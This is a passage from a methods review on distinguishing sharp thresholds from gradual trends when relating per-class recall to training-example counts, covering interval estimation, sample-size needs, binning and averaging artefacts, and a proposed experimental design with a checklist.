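Test inversion does better. The researcher fixes γ at each possible value in turn, refits the other constants, and keeps every γ whose fit is not significantly worse than the best. With critical values from a bootstrap, Hansen's intervals contained the true location 87% to 91% of the time. For the debt data, the 90% interval ran from 31% to 70% of GDP. Hansen searched only between 10% and 70%, so the upper end is the edge of the search range.

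The precision of the estimated location also depends on whether the break is a jump or a bend. When the sample is large, doubling the number of classes halves the error for a jump, but halving the error for a bend takes four times as many classes. *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing* (2022) shows that if the researcher does not know the type of break, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many. The paper also provides a bootstrap test to distinguish a bend from a jump.

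*Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019) describes how to construct intervals by bootstrap test inversion that work whether the break is a jump or a bend. According to *New critical values for likelihood ratio inference of threshold regression* (Yu, 2026), a widely used set of critical values from 2000 makes the interval wider than necessary when the break is known to be a jump. For a bend in binomial data, Muggeo's software offers only the approximate standard-error interval, and that interval is reliable only when the bend is clear.

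### How much data the comparison needs

Even detecting a difference between two groups of classes takes many test cases. To tell a recall of 0.6 from one of 0.7 with 80% power at the 5% level, each side needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² ≈ 353 test cases

This assumes that all classes on the same side are equally difficult. If they differ, with ρ = 0.107, the requirement grows:

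| Test cases per class | Classes needed on each side | Test cases on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | 354 |
| 3 | 143 | 429 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 |
| 100 | 41 | 4,100 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 39,000 |

Larger test sets soon stop helping, because averaging out differences in difficulty between classes takes at least 38 classes on each side of the proposed threshold. For rare classes, the problem is usually too few test cases per class. With a 95/5 split, classes with about 57 training examples have three test cases each, so a comparison needs 143 such classes within a narrow range of training counts.

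A difference in recall between classes below and above a cutoff fits a gradual trend as well as a threshold, so telling them apart takes a further test. Suppose recall rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, from 0.4 at 10 training examples to 0.8 at 1,000, with classes spread evenly along that scale. The best-fitting step goes from 0.5 to 0.7 at 100 examples and is never more than 0.1 away from the line.Roughly 275 classes with three test cases each, or 130 with ten, are needed for the line to fit better than the step by about 10 in −2 log L on average. Even with unlimited test cases, about 70 classes are needed. Nie and colleagues had 42 veterinary codes, too few for this comparison.

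Hospital collections with thousands of codes have enough data to distinguish a threshold from a gradual trend. The main obstacle is that rare and common codes may differ in difficulty, and no test for a threshold can correct for that.

### Recent tests on learning curves and scaling results

Most published tests of this kind concern the size of the whole training set or of the model. The most thorough is in *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), which does not assume a formula for the error curve. On a linear axis, a log-linear or saturating error curve is convex, meaning that each extra example helps less than the one before, but a curve that stays flat and then drops suddenly is not. The paper therefore checks whether the error at any size lies above the straight line between the errors at a smaller and a larger size.

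Their database covers 28 learning algorithms and 265 datasets of tabular data, with eight training sizes per doubling and 25 repeats at each size. They tested only the largest violation in each curve and corrected its p-value for the number of possible triples of sizes. With 50 sizes there are 19,600 triples, so a violation would need a p-value below about 0.0000026 to be significant.

On 72 carefully selected datasets, 10.3% of the curves violated convexity. In an older database with a quarter as many training-set sizes per curve, 5.7% did, barely above the 5% that false alarms alone could produce. Testing too few training-set sizes can therefore hide the shape of a curve. Some violations are not thresholds, because error sometimes rises before it falls again. But some neural networks improved suddenly, and Yan and colleagues know of no earlier examples on real datasets. Standardising the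 input features removed most of the irregularities in these networks' curves, so a jump can depend on preprocessing as well as on the amount of data.

Claims about a curve's shape sometimes rest on very little evidence. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) fits straight lines on logarithmic axes to the scores of three model sizes and interprets R² values of 0.76 to 0.86 as a sign of abrupt jumps. But scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 at three equally spaced sizes give an R² of 0.75, and a curve that rises and levels off smoothly could produce them. Resampling does not help with so few points. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a bootstrap error from three points "essentially degenerate" because the points almost fully determine the line.

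Studies also define the location of a jump differently. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three connected line segments to a score during training and places the jump at the first bend. Earlier work used the steepest point or the first score above a fixed value. These definitions can give very different locations. For example, if the S-shaped formula given earlier has a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1, a midpoint at 100 examples and d = 2, the score passes 0.1 at 33 examples, rises most steeply on a logarithmic axis at 100, and passes 0.9 at 300.

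### How false thresholds and false trends arise

**Unequal bins** can make a gradual trend look like a threshold. Suppose recall is 0.2 + 0.2 log10(n), where n is the number of training examples in a class, and a bar chart groups classes into 1–10, 10–50, 50–100 and 100–10,000 examples. If classes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the bars have heights of 0.30, 0.47, 0.57 and 0.80. The largest rise comes after 100 examples, but only because the last bar covers a hundredfold increase in examples, while the one before it covers a doubling.

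Requiring a minimum number of test cases per class can hide a threshold. With a 95/5 split and a minimum of ten test cases, as in Cook and colleagues' plot, the rarest classes are left out. If recall really jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at 50 training examples, every remaining class has a true recall of 0.8, so the number of training examples seems to have no effect.

A gradual trend can look like a threshold because recall cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the log-odds of a correct answer are −5 + 2.5 log10(n), where n is the number of training examples, they rise by 2.5 with every tenfold increase in n. But recall at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples is 0.01, 0.08, 0.50, 0.92 and 0.99, which looks like a threshold near 100. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because a model can guess some answers correctly, and guessing hides any knowledge too weak to change the answer.

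Averaging recall across classes with different thresholds makes separate jumps look like a gradual trend. A false threshold can also appear if the mix of classes changes with the number of training examples. Suppose hard classes have a recall of 0.4 and easy ones 0.8, however many training examples they have. If 90% of the classes below 100 examples are hard and 90% of those above are easy, average recall jumps from 0.44 to 0.76 at 100 examples, even though collecting more examples would not raise the recall of any class.

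For decades, medical statisticians have criticised the practice of choosing a cut-off from the data. In studies of tumour markers, some researchers try every value of the marker as a cut-off, keep the one with the lowest p-value and report that p-value without correction. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) called this the minimum P-value method and regretted that it still appeared in cancer journals.

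Searching for the best cut-off can give misleading results. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* examines whether a gene's activity predicts survival in three groups of patients with brain tumours. In one group, the best cut-off gave a p-value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction for the search. The best cut-off also differed between groups, falling at the 25th percentile, near the median and at the 67th percentile, and in one group the apparent effect ran in the opposite direction.

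Splitting at the median or another percentile set in advance avoids this bias, according to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*. But two groups cannot reveal a non-linear relationship, as *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out, so comparing "rare" with "common" classes cannot distinguish a threshold from a linear trend. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, notes that many statisticians therefore prefer three or more groups, and stresses that researchers should define them without looking at the data.

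Ecologists have a similar dispute about how ecosystems respond to environmental change. According to *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, many single studies report thresholds, but a synthesis across studies did not support them. The single studies could have found thresholds because they searched for cut-offs, or the synthesis could have missed them because it averaged over ecosystems with different thresholds.

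### A design that could decide the matter

To distinguish a threshold from a gradual trend, researchers could assign training counts to classes instead of observing existing ones. They could use 96 classes with at least 8,192 examples each, and 12 counts that double from 4 to 8,192. In each training run, eight classes would get each count, for the same total of 131,040 examples. The counts would rotate between runs, so after 12 runs every class would have had every count. The researchers could then draw a separate curve for each class, so that differences in difficulty between classes wouldn't affect its shape. If the results suggest a jump, testing more counts around it would show how steep it is.

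To test whether a threshold depends on the number of rare examples or on their share of the dataset, the researchers would repeat all the runs with about 1.2 million added examples of other classes, making the dataset ten times as large. A threshold at 64 examples, for instance, would stay there if it depends on the number but move to 640 if it depends on the share. The researchers should train for the same number of passes over both datasets, so that each rare example appears equally often. The larger dataset then requires more training steps, so they should also run a check that varies only the number of steps.

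Every class would have 400 test cases, which keeps the standard error of recall for one model at or below 0.025. To check whether the decision rule had created a jump in accuracy, the researchers would also record the probability the model assigns to the correct class, and recalculate recall with a cut-off corrected for each class's share of the training data.

Each set of 12 runs needs several repeats with new seeds and newly drawn examples. Ten repeats at both dataset sizes make 240 runs, which is realistic for small models. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) shows how to calculate intervals for such data by resampling the draws of training text and then the seeds within each draw. That study had only three draws, which can be resampled in just ten combinations, and it acknowledges that this makes its intervals imprecise.

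Ten repeats are too few to show whether scores form two clusters. The researchers could train 80 or more models at each of the two or three counts where scores vary most, as Zhao and colleagues did for each of their data mixtures. They could then apply Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. For Zhao and colleagues' mixture with 10% exam questions, the test confirmed that the models' losses formed clusters (p < 0.001). Among poorly performing models, some clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy.

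Before the first run, the researchers should state what would count as a threshold. They could fit the S-shaped formula to each class and call a rise abrupt if d is at least 4, which means that most of the rise happens within a threefold increase in examples. A d of 1 or less would count as gradual, and values in between would be inconclusive.

This design measures the effect of the number of examples, but not the effect of whatever else makes naturally rare classes difficult. It also requires classes that were absent from the model's pretraining data, so the researchers would have to train a model from scratch or invent the classes.

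### Checklist for a published scatter plot

1. Find the number of test cases behind each point. For the rarest classes, use a Wilson interval to judge how much of the scatter could be chance.
2. Work out the lowest training count that the plot can show, given the split and any minimum test count. A claim about lower counts has no support in the plot.
3. Check whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic and whether any bins are equally wide on it.
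4. See whether the researchers also fitted a log-linear trend and a saturating curve.
5. Find out how they chose the location of the threshold. If they chose it from the same data, the p-value and the interval should allow for the search.
6. Compare individual classes just below and just above the threshold. Differences between distant groups are no evidence of a jump.
7. Look for other differences between rare and common classes, such as label quality or the accuracy of a model that never trained on these examples.
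8. Check whether the score depends on exact matches or on a single cut-off for all classes, and look for a continuous score.
9. Count the training runs. With one run, a jump may belong to that seed.
10. Ask whether count and share rose together. If they did, the plot cannot show which of them matters.
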